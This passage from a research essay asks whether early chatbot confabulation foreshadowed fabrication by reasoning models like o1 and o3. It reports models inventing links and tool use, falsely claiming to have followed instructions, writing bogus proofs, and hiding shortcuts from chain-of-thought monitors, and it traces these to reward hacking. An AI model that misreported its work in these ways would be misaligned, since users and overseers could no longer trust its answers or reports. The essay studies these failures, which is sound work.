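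Sahil also offered a second explanation, which Demski distinguished from the first. Training that makes a chain of thought agree with the final answer can change either one. If a model already tends to invent links, training could shape the reasoning to lead up to them instead of correcting the links to fit the reasoning. Demski thought that whether this happens depends on training details that outsiders might not know.

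### Whether o1 had evidence that the links were false

Another reader questioned whether o1 was knowingly making anything up. A model that can't retrieve a web page may still have memorized its address, as language models have with many addresses. The website Sally's Baking Addiction exists and has many brownie recipes, and when this reader asked GPT-4o about the link, its answer treated the address as real. "Plausible" can also mean "reasonable", so the chain of thought may only have described a plan to include sensible references from memory.

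Demski replied that the chain of thought contrasts "actual" links with "plausible" ones while stating that the model cannot retrieve any. Demski thought this made it fairly likely that "plausible" meant "not actual", but conceded that the evidence was not ironclad.

The objection weakens the claim that o1 deceived its user, but most of Sahil's mechanism still holds. A judge that cannot open links will reward a sincere wrong guess as much as a deliberate invention. If the objection is right, the brownie links were confident guesses from memory, and the incentive to guess rather than abstain is enough to explain them. OpenAI's label of "intentional" is accurate only if o1 invented the links deliberately. The evidence for that is its chain of thought, which OpenAI warned might not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning.

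### Proofs of false statements

Demski predicted from this hypothesis that the same gap should appear wherever the reward cannot distinguish an answer that looks good from a correct one. In advanced mathematics, for example, o1's chain of thought might contain explicit reasoning about whether to include false but plausible steps. As weak support, Demski reported asking o1 to prove a statement and also its opposite, and receiving a "proof" of each.

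The prediction has two parts, and later research supports them to very different degrees. The first is that models will present false mathematics as sound. In March 2025, a month before o3, *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* reported that reasoning models given olympiad-level problems sometimes guessed, assumed symmetry or fabricated outright. In one case a model assumed a problem was symmetrical and got 3081 instead of 2625. The paper also pointed out that neither automatic answer checks nor model judges can reliably determine whether the reasoning is rigorous, a blind spot of the kind Sahil's explanation requires.

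Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, ran a larger version of Demski's informal test. They had a model turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into false but believable theorems. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and refined the results. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40, which is wrong. The test had 504 such problems, and a tested model failed if it missed the flaw and wrote a proof.

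GPT-5 did best of the ten models but still "proved" 29% of the false theorems. OpenAI's o4-mini, released with o3, proved 47%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 proved 70%. The models failed more often on harder problems. On problems that require a proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it could not. When a model cannot find a real proof, it is apparently easier for it to produce a plausible one.

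In May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* introduced a harder test. It took 87 statements from the abstracts of recent research papers, altered them to contradict the originals, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it said that the statement was false or that it could not supply a proof. The table compares the failures with scores on the proofs in the 2026 USA Math Olympiad.

| Model | Olympiad score | False research statements it claimed to prove |
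|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 95.5% |

Stronger models claimed fewer false proofs, which agrees with Petrov and colleagues' finding that more capable models tend to do this less. But skill at proofs doesn't fully explain the differences, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored only three points apart on the olympiad, yet GPT-5.4 claimed more than twice as many false proofs.

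These results support the first part of Demski's prediction, since models that can write excellent proofs also readily write bogus ones. They do not confirm the cause, because neither study trained a model under different rewards, and a request to prove something already implies that it is true. A model might also have learned to accept every premise because its training problems were nearly all sound, so objecting never earned a reward. That would be another case of a reward that gives no credit for abstaining, but it could happen even if the judge never mistook bad proofs for good ones.

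### Reasoning that does not admit the trick

The second part of the prediction, that the chain of thought would openly plan the false steps, has held up less well. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) examined frontier models' solutions to hard mathematics problems. Some reached the right answer through a clearly illogical step, making a speculative result look rigorously proven. The chain of thought did not acknowledge the shortcut, although the same model classified the step as illogical when asked about it separately. This is similar to o1-preview's correct answer about what users want from a reference.

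Arcuschin and colleagues also noticed that longer reasoning could lead a model to invent grounds for an answer instead of honestly declining to give one. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined some comparison questions for lack of information when it could use up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. When the limit was 64,000, it reasoned for longer and invented grounds for answering yes or no. This affected few questions, and the model was still among the most faithful they tested.

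Silent fabrication also occurred outside mathematics. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) gave models puzzles about whether one person could contact another through a chain of acquaintances with a missing link. It found no stated intention to deceive in the chains of thought of two open Qwen3 models. The models added facts that the puzzles did not contain and reasoned from them.

One case from 2026 comes closer to what Demski had in mind. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the model being asked to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. The model soon recognised that the problem was underspecified, but still began by attempting a genuine proof. After failing repeatedly, it turned to a trivial case with the free variables set to zero and reworked this approach 56 times. It then confidently presented a wrong proof. As in the brownies example, the model noted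 the obstacle in its reasoning but disregarded it in its answer. Anthropic included the case to illustrate signs of distress and did not say how often this happens.

Open planning may be rare because training doesn't require it. Like Sahil, Wang and colleagues describe a mechanism in which an evaluator that rewards plausible-looking reasoning teaches a model to produce it, regardless of the model's underlying computation. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model rely more on hints in its prompt without mentioning them correspondingly more often. A monitor that depends on admissions in the chain of thought, like the one OpenAI used for o1, would miss many fabrications of this kind.

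### Rewarding the admission

In August 2025 OpenAI gave an explanation similar to Sahil's. It said that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders during reinforcement learning, even when their reasoning indicates uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. Unlike the suggestion in the o1 card, this explanation does not single out RLHF or user satisfaction.

OpenAI also changed the training accordingly, giving gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them. In some tasks, OpenAI disabled a web browser that the model needed, a situation in which earlier models had invented the missing information. Other tasks were missing an image that the user had asked about or the network access that a programming job required.

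On tests of the same kinds, the share of deceptive responses was much lower than o3's. It was 11% instead of 61% with a broken browsing tool, 9% instead of 87% with a missing image, and 17% instead of 47% on programming tasks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the new reward, because the two models differ in other ways and the tests closely resembled the training. Still, we would expect this improvement if the earlier training had rewarded plausible answers but not admissions such as "I can't open that page".

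References remained a weak point in later models. In real conversations, gpt-5-thinking was more deceptive than o3 in only one category, omitting citations despite an instruction to include them, although many of those cases had no relevant source. In 2026 OpenAI was still checking GPT-5.4 Thinking for a behaviour it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and labelled "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

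## Was chatbot confabulation read as an early warning before 2025?

When o1 invented its brownie links in September 2024, ordinary chatbots had been making up references for nearly two years. Most people called this hallucination. This section uses "confabulation" for fabrication by the chatbots of 2022 to 2024, to distinguish it from fabrication by reasoning models. People who thought rewards caused confabulation had reason to expect more of it once developers trained harder on rewards, while those who attributed it to gaps in the model's knowledge would have expected it to decrease as models learned more.

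The two camps overlapped. Several people who blamed the reward also thought developers would soon fix the problem, so we can't reliably infer an author's forecast from their view of the cause.

### OpenAI's diagnosis at the launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI itself was among the first to blame the reward. In the post that introduced ChatGPT (2022), it put plausible but wrong answers at the top of its list of limitations and gave three reasons why they were hard to fix:

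- During reinforcement learning, there was "currently no source of truth".
- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
- Imitation misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows and not on what the person writing the example knows.

The last reason is the argument Schulman made at Berkeley five months later. The first is about the reward, which came from trainers ranking several of ChatGPT's answers by quality, so falsehood lowered an answer's rank only if a trainer noticed it. OpenAI also observed that trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, but it blamed this preference for the model's wordiness, not for its errors.

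In the same post, OpenAI credited RLHF with substantially reducing untruthful output, and it did not suggest that reinforcement learning made confabulation worse. On this view, the reward had failed to remove an existing fault.

The diagnosis even suggested the opposite of what happened with o3. If a reward goes wrong because it has no source of truth, the obvious fix is a reward that has one, such as a comparison with a reference answer. A reader who accepted the diagnosis would have expected correctness-based training to reduce confabulation. The second reason was the better clue, because every kind of reward has to assign some score to declining to answer.

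### Helpful, truthful and inoffensive

Some critics were more pessimistic in the weeks after the launch. They argued that RLHF trains a chatbot to satisfy raters who want answers that are helpful, true and inoffensive. When the chatbot has no answer, helpfulness and truth conflict, and it makes something up because that sounds more helpful than admitting it doesn't know. On this view, if raters penalise unhelpful answers, they get more false ones, and if they penalise false answers, they may get more offensive ones.

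This reading is about invented facts in particular, and it attributes them to the reward. The critics drew the much broader lesson that the leading AI companies could not control their own products. They expected OpenAI to fix most of the embarrassing answers within months or years. They feared that cleverer future systems would behave well only when observed, so they did not forecast that chatbots would make up more facts.

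The diagnosis was also hard for outsiders to check. One early user described a conversation in which ChatGPT kept defending its mistakes. Readers asked whether it had learned to do this because it was rewarded in training, or whether it was continuing the conversation in a likely way. Nobody could tell from the transcript, because a model trained only to predict text might have written the same replies.

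Supporters of research on RLHF blamed the method less. They argued in early 2023 that it repairs basic faults of pretrained models, and that training by imitation would have produced a fairly similar chatbot. They granted that human approval can favour behaviour that only looks fine, and they wanted researchers to reproduce cases of models misleading their overseers in order to study them. But they counted obvious untruths among the more mundane failures, and expected most of the serious difficulties to appear, if at all, only once models reached or exceeded human ability. They therefore saw a risk in approval-based rewards but did not treat ChatGPT's fabrications as the start of the problem.

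### Steinhardt's forecast of deception

The most developed forecast came from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley. In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), he asked which abilities future models would acquire as they grew, and named deception as one of the two that worried him most. He defined deception, without requiring intent, as fooling or manipulating a human supervisor instead of doing the task because this earns an equal or better reward.

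Steinhardt thought existing chatbots already showed mild forms of it. InstructGPT often began its answers by saying that a question had no single right answer when the question had one. ChatGPT often claimed not to know things it did know, and it once denied having suggested that tequila contains sugar, after remarking on tequila's "relatively high sugar content". Steinhardt suspected that raters' scores encouraged all of this, for instance because raters marked down answers that contradicted their beliefs more than they marked down hedging.

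Only the tequila case resembles confabulation. The false claims of ignorance are the opposite of o3's behavior on PersonQA, where it answered questions it should have declined.

Steinhardt expected deception to get worse for three reasons. More feedback would give models more information about raters' blind spots. Longer conversations would let them adapt to a particular person. And models with internet access could also mislead people through their actions, for example by planting an answer on a web forum and then citing it.

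For blatant deception, which he illustrated with fabricated facts, he predicted a particular pattern. Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that nobody catches gets 6.5, and one that a rater catches gets 1. If *q* is the chance of escaping detection, deception pays only when

6.5*q* + (1 − *q*) > 6,

which means *q* must exceed 5/5.5, or about 91%. A model that escapes 85% of the time averages 5.7 points and does better to be honest, while one that escapes 95% of the time averages 6.2. Blatant deception should therefore be rare until models become very good at it, and could then spread quickly.

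The 91% threshold depends on the score an honest answer would have earned. Steinhardt compared deception with a good answer, but a model that cannot do the task cannot give one. If raters give 3 points for an admission of failure, the threshold drops to 2/5.5, or 36%. The essay's calculation therefore describes a model that could do the task but might score higher by cheating, which is a poor match for the situation in which chatbots usually confabulate.

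Steinhardt seems to have set that situation aside deliberately. A footnote excludes from blatant deception any falsehood told where the model "typically struggles to find the correct answer". This exclusion covers an invented birthday but not a false report of having run code, since a model that cannot run code can establish without difficult research that it ran none.

The essay also discusses correctness-based training, in which developers have a model write several chains of thought and train it on those that reach the reference answer. Steinhardt worried that this would teach models to plan, and that better planners would find more flaws in their rewards. He put the chance that deception and planning would both lead to reward hacking in future models at over 50%. So in February 2023 he discussed rewards for approval and rewards for correctness in the same argument, and predicted that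 things would get worse. But he linked misleading statements to approval rewards and planning to correctness rewards, and did not ask whether rewarding correct answers might produce invented ones.

### A gap in the model's knowledge

Researchers who specialised in hallucination mostly focused on causes other than RLHF. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), one of the period's major surveys of the subject, groups the causes under data, training and the process by which a model picks its words. It covers ten causes, one of which is RLHF.

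Their paragraph on RLHF deals with sycophancy. They cite evidence that a model's internal activity can carry information about whether a statement is true even when its answer doesn't match that information. They attribute this mismatch to raters and reward models that favour agreeable answers over truthful ones. This doesn't obviously explain invented references that don't flatter the user.

The survey gives more space to what it calls the knowledge boundary. A model's training text may contain little about a rare disease, and nothing about last month's news or a novel excluded for copyright reasons. When asked about such topics, the model tends to make up an answer. In one of the survey's examples, a model asked about the Eiffel Tower's environmental impact answers that building the tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.

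Huang and colleagues came close to the guessing argument when they observed that supervised fine-tuning typically makes a model complete every answer and gives it no way to express uncertainty, so that it fabricates when it should decline. A reward that gives no credit for abstaining has the same effect, but they made the point only about imitation. They also listed poor reasoning as a cause of hallucination, as when a model has the facts it needs but cannot combine them. A reader would naturally conclude that a model trained to reason better should hallucinate less.

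The survey divides hallucinations into conflicts with real-world facts and conflicts with the user's instructions, the supplied text or the model's own logic. A model's false account of what it has just done does not fit well into any of these categories. Someone who used them to look for problems would have counted factual errors, such as wrong birthdays, but missed a model's claim to have used a laptop that didn't exist.

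### Promises with dates

Heads of AI companies were constantly asked about hallucination, and some predicted when it would improve. The most famous prediction came in June 2023, when a computer scientist in Delhi who used language models to invent recipes told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a made-up ingredient was a serious problem. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt...*, reports Altman's reply that the problem would be in a much better place in "a year and a half, two years", and that people would no longer talk about it by then. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, within the period he predicted, December 2024 to June 2025.

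Neither Altman nor Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, mentioned the training reward. Altman described the task as teaching a model when users want creativity and when they want accuracy. Amodei told O'Brien that models are designed to predict the next word and will sometimes do so inaccurately.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, expected reinforcement learning from human feedback to make hallucinations fade over time, according to Turing Post's summary of a March 2023 *IEEE Spectrum* article. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, doubted that human feedback would be enough. But he blamed the architecture of language models, which is in place before any reward is given, so his scepticism gave no reason to think that more reinforcement learning would do harm.

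Raza Habib, who ran a start-up called Humanloop, blamed training for hallucination but was still optimistic about fixing it. Royle (2024), in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*, quotes his explanation that models are well calibrated after pretraining and that training on human preferences then undoes this. Habib reasoned that developers only have to preserve knowledge the model already has, and he expected them to manage this within a year. He was speaking on 16 April 2024, exactly one year before OpenAI released o3.

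Habib's premise that the fault could be fixed has held up better than the deadline. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, models that had learned to bluff still contained the information that would have exposed the bluff. OpenAI later cut deceptive answers sharply by rewarding admissions, which suggests the fault was fixable. The promises to fix it by a set date failed mainly because developers had not yet changed what they rewarded.

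Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien that the problem could not be fixed. She argued that everything a language model writes is made up, and is right only when it happens to match the facts. She added that even if developers tuned models to be right more often, the remaining errors would probably be more obscure and harder for readers to notice. In 2026, Pang and colleagues found something similar in models that answer questions about images. But Bender's argument does not depend on training with rewards, and it would hold even if the number of errors fell.

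Some businesspeople saw little wrong with confabulation. The president of Jasper, a company that sells AI marketing text, called hallucinations an added bonus because customers got ideas from them, and Habib thought that models would need to propose strange things to create knowledge. People who find the behaviour useful are unlikely to look for a warning in it.

### A warning from o3-mini

Brendan Halstead and Alek Westover drew an unusually clear connection between a reasoning model's reward and its false reports, but their analysis came slightly too late to count. They wrote about o3-mini, which OpenAI released at the end of January 2025.

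They asked the model to trace a short program line by line and report what it would print. The program finds the prime factors of 6,340,427, which are 1,861 and 3,407. They also told the model to say afterwards whether it had skipped any steps. In their main example, o3-mini tried a few shortcuts and wrongly concluded that the number was prime. It noted in its reasoning that it had not followed the instructions, but then assured the user that it had.

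Halstead and Westover attributed this to OpenAI's method for teaching its reasoning models a written set of rules. In its second stage, a reward model scores how well each answer follows a rule, without access to the chain of thought. A model that took a shortcut can start again, admit the shortcut, or falsely claim to have followed instructions. Because the reward model sees only the answer, it will rate the false claim highest, other things being equal. They predicted that models trained with more computing power would lie more often in response to such prompts.

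They then compared o1 with o1-preview, which had not gone through the second stage, according to their reading of OpenAI's documents. They ran five versions of the prompt about thirty times each on both models. A false claim to have run the program properly appeared in 61 of o1-preview's 151 answers and 123 of o1's 150. An admission of failure appeared in 60 of o1-preview's answers and three of o1's.

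The difference is large, but its cause is uncertain. The two models differ in other ways, and o1-preview lied often even without the suspected stage. OpenAI's monitor had flagged far fewer deceptive answers from o1 than from o1-preview. One detail also counts against the explanation. Halstead and Westover thought models lie more when they are confident of the result, because o3-mini lied more when a comment in the program hinted that the number was prime. With the o1 models, however, removing that comment slightly increased the number of false claims.

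They first contrasted o3-mini with older chatbots. They pointed out that when an ordinary model falsely claims to have finished a task, an observer cannot easily tell whether the cause is hallucination, sycophancy or deliberate deception. A chain of thought offers some evidence of which it is. The difficulty of telling these causes apart helps to explain why few people saw confabulation as a warning.

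### Transluce's old and new causes

After testing o3, Transluce made the first systematic comparison with earlier models and found that the o-series models falsely claimed to have run code more often than the GPT models did. Transluce considered hallucination, reward hacking and sycophancy known causes of false statements, but judged that they did not fully explain this difference. It therefore proposed outcome-based reinforcement learning and the discarding of chains of thought as further causes specific to reasoning models.

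Transluce had two hypotheses about how outcome-based training might worsen fabrication. The first was that models guess blindly, a familiar response when they get no reward for admitting failure.

The second is that pretending to use a code tool may help a model find correct answers. Suppose a model gets 60% of its sums right when it reasons in ordinary prose, and 65% when it pretends to type commands into a computer, because this makes it set out the steps in order. Rewarding correct answers will then encourage the pretence. This does no harm during training, but a user who reads that the model ran some code will believe it did.

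This hypothesis adds to the earlier warnings a reason why checking the final answer might favour a false report. Transluce did not train models to test it.

Discarded chains of thought result from how OpenAI runs the models, not from how it rewards them. The software removes the reasoning behind an answer before the user's next message. Earlier chatbots had no hidden reasoning to lose. If the user asks how the model arrived at a number, the model has no record of it and may produce a plausible explanation. The missing record explains why the model lacks the true account, but not why it invents an account instead of saying that it has none.

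Dividing the causes into old and new by stage of training hides a similarity. A model that guesses blindly under a reward for correct answers is responding to the same incentive as one that guesses for a rater who gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. The application to reasoning models was new in April 2025.

Steinhardt co-wrote both Transluce's report and the 2024 experiment on RLHF by Wen and colleagues, so the essay, the experiment and the report should not count as three independent sources.

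### Over-optimisation returns

Lambert, whose textbook covers RLHF, placed o3 in a longer history. In *OpenAI's o3* (2025), he described the model's odd behaviour as the return of over-optimisation, which happens when a learning system is stronger than the reward or environment it learns from and so exploits the flaws in it. He distinguished three periods:

- In the early work on simulated robots, the environments were fragile. One of Lambert's own systems was supposed to teach a two-legged "half-cheetah" to run, and it learned to turn cartwheels instead.
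- With RLHF, the reward was a poor stand-in for what people wanted. Pushed too far, models repeated random words and gibberish.
- With automatically checked rewards, over-optimisation leaves models very effective at their tasks but makes them stranger, and worse at explaining themselves.

Lambert connected o3 with reward hacking in general and did not describe the chatbot confabulation of 2022 to 2024 as a forerunner. The word "return" suggests that o3 repeated a failure of the chatbots, but the chatbot failure in his history is gibberish, which no user would mistake for a fact.

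Lambert suggested two ways the training might have gone wrong. OpenAI may have used language models as judges on a large scale, alongside strict checks of mathematics and code, or the system may sometimes have mistaken a fake tool call for a real and successful one. He thought that after a few such mistakes, the model would quickly learn to fake more.

A checker that occasionally accepts fake tool calls would not always be enough to teach a model to fake them. Suppose a real call earns the reward 70% of the time and the checker accepts 5% of fakes. Real calls then earn the reward fourteen times as often, so training should discourage fakes. But if the tool is broken, a real call never earns the reward, and a fake with a 5% chance is the better option. The explanation is therefore most plausible if training included tasks that the model could not complete honestly. It also suggests a simple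 remedy, which Lambert mentioned. The computer that runs the tools can record whether an action took place, and developers can base the reward on that record.

The day after the essay appeared, Lambert endorsed the theory about lenient judges and said he should have worked it out while writing, because the facts had been "sort of screaming at me". He is an expert on RLHF and was writing about o3 at the time, so if he missed the connection, it was hardly obvious in 2023.

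When the first reasoning models appeared, Karpathy joked that reinforcement learning is working properly once a model's chain of thought stops being English. Lambert later called o3's invented actions the equivalent of this. But Karpathy's remark was about unreadable reasoning, and nobody could have predicted from it that a model would claim to use an imaginary laptop.

### Was an old problem back?

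The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected users' experiences in *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (2025). o3 told one user looking for oatmeal that it had made several phone calls to a café, all within eight seconds. When another user asked for the sources behind a claim about scholarships, o3 cited private chats and in-person conversations.

Such stories are difficult to reconcile with Steinhardt's forecast that blatant fabrication would appear only once models could go undetected more than 90% of the time. No attentive rater would believe the phone calls took place, so it is more likely that the training did not check such claims than that o3 had become highly skilled at deception.

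Mowshowitz also discussed a claim by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, that language models had been "aligned by default" whereas agents trained with reinforcement learning hack their rewards by default. Another commentator, Caleb Parikh, replied that this is right only if RLHF does not count as reinforcement learning and if Sydney, the Bing chatbot that had berated its users in early 2023, was not misaligned. Mowshowitz partly agreed with both. He thought RLHF had given chatbots roughly the right manner, which was good enough for conversation, and that they had been unable to find most ways of cheating, whereas reasoning models could find them and used them.

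On this account, the skill to exploit an old underlying weakness was new. The account does not fit o3's errors on PersonQA very well, because guessing a stranger's birthday takes no skill.

Readers of the essay argued over the same point. One recalled that GPT-4 had constantly made things up in its early days and thought a familiar problem had returned. Another objected that "hallucination" had always covered two different things, and that o3's reasoning sometimes showed it planning to give an answer the user would not want. A third doubted that this was a plan, arguing that a model can have relevant information and not use it while writing. For example, a model asked to write a small child's thoughts may make them too sophisticated and then, if questioned, explain that no child thinks like that.

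This dispute matters less for tracing causes than the participants supposed, because an unchecked answer earns the same reward whether it is a sincere guess or a deliberate invention, as with the brownie links.

Mowshowitz treated o3 as an early warning. He thought it was good news that its lies were so transparent, because they alerted people to what more capable models might do. He feared that penalising only the lies developers can detect would teach models to lie more convincingly. Few people had said anything similar about ChatGPT's confabulation.

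### The links drawn in advance

Before 2025, people had linked confabulation to rewards, but almost always to rewards based on human approval. OpenAI and its critics made that link within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and Steinhardt added a forecast that deception would grow. In September 2024, Sahil applied the idea to a reasoning model when explaining the brownie links, with an AI judge in place of the human rater. This was the clearest connection anyone made in advance between chatbots and reasoning models.

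The link to rewards for correct answers came later. Goldberg had supplied the main part of it in 2023, when he insisted that an abstention must score better than an error, but he presented this as advice on reducing hallucination. In April 2025, Transluce used the same point to explain why a reasoning model might fabricate more. The ideas that a model might gain accuracy by pretending to use a tool and that a checker might credit fake tool calls also date from that month.

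Some relevant texts may still be undiscovered because writers used such different terms. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT mentions plausible but incorrect answers and never uses the word "hallucination". Steinhardt discussed fabricated facts under deception, Leo Gao wrote about calibration, and others preferred "lying" or "sycophancy". A search for any one of these terms will miss most of the relevant texts. Talks and podcasts leave little searchable text, and AI companies seldom publish their internal discussions, although their staff were the only people who knew what the rewards checked.

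A document's date can also mislead, because some sentences may have been added months later. The survey by Huang and colleagues first appeared in November 2023, but the revised version mentions Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race in July 2024. When authors edit blog posts without notice, it may be impossible to tell when a sentence was added.
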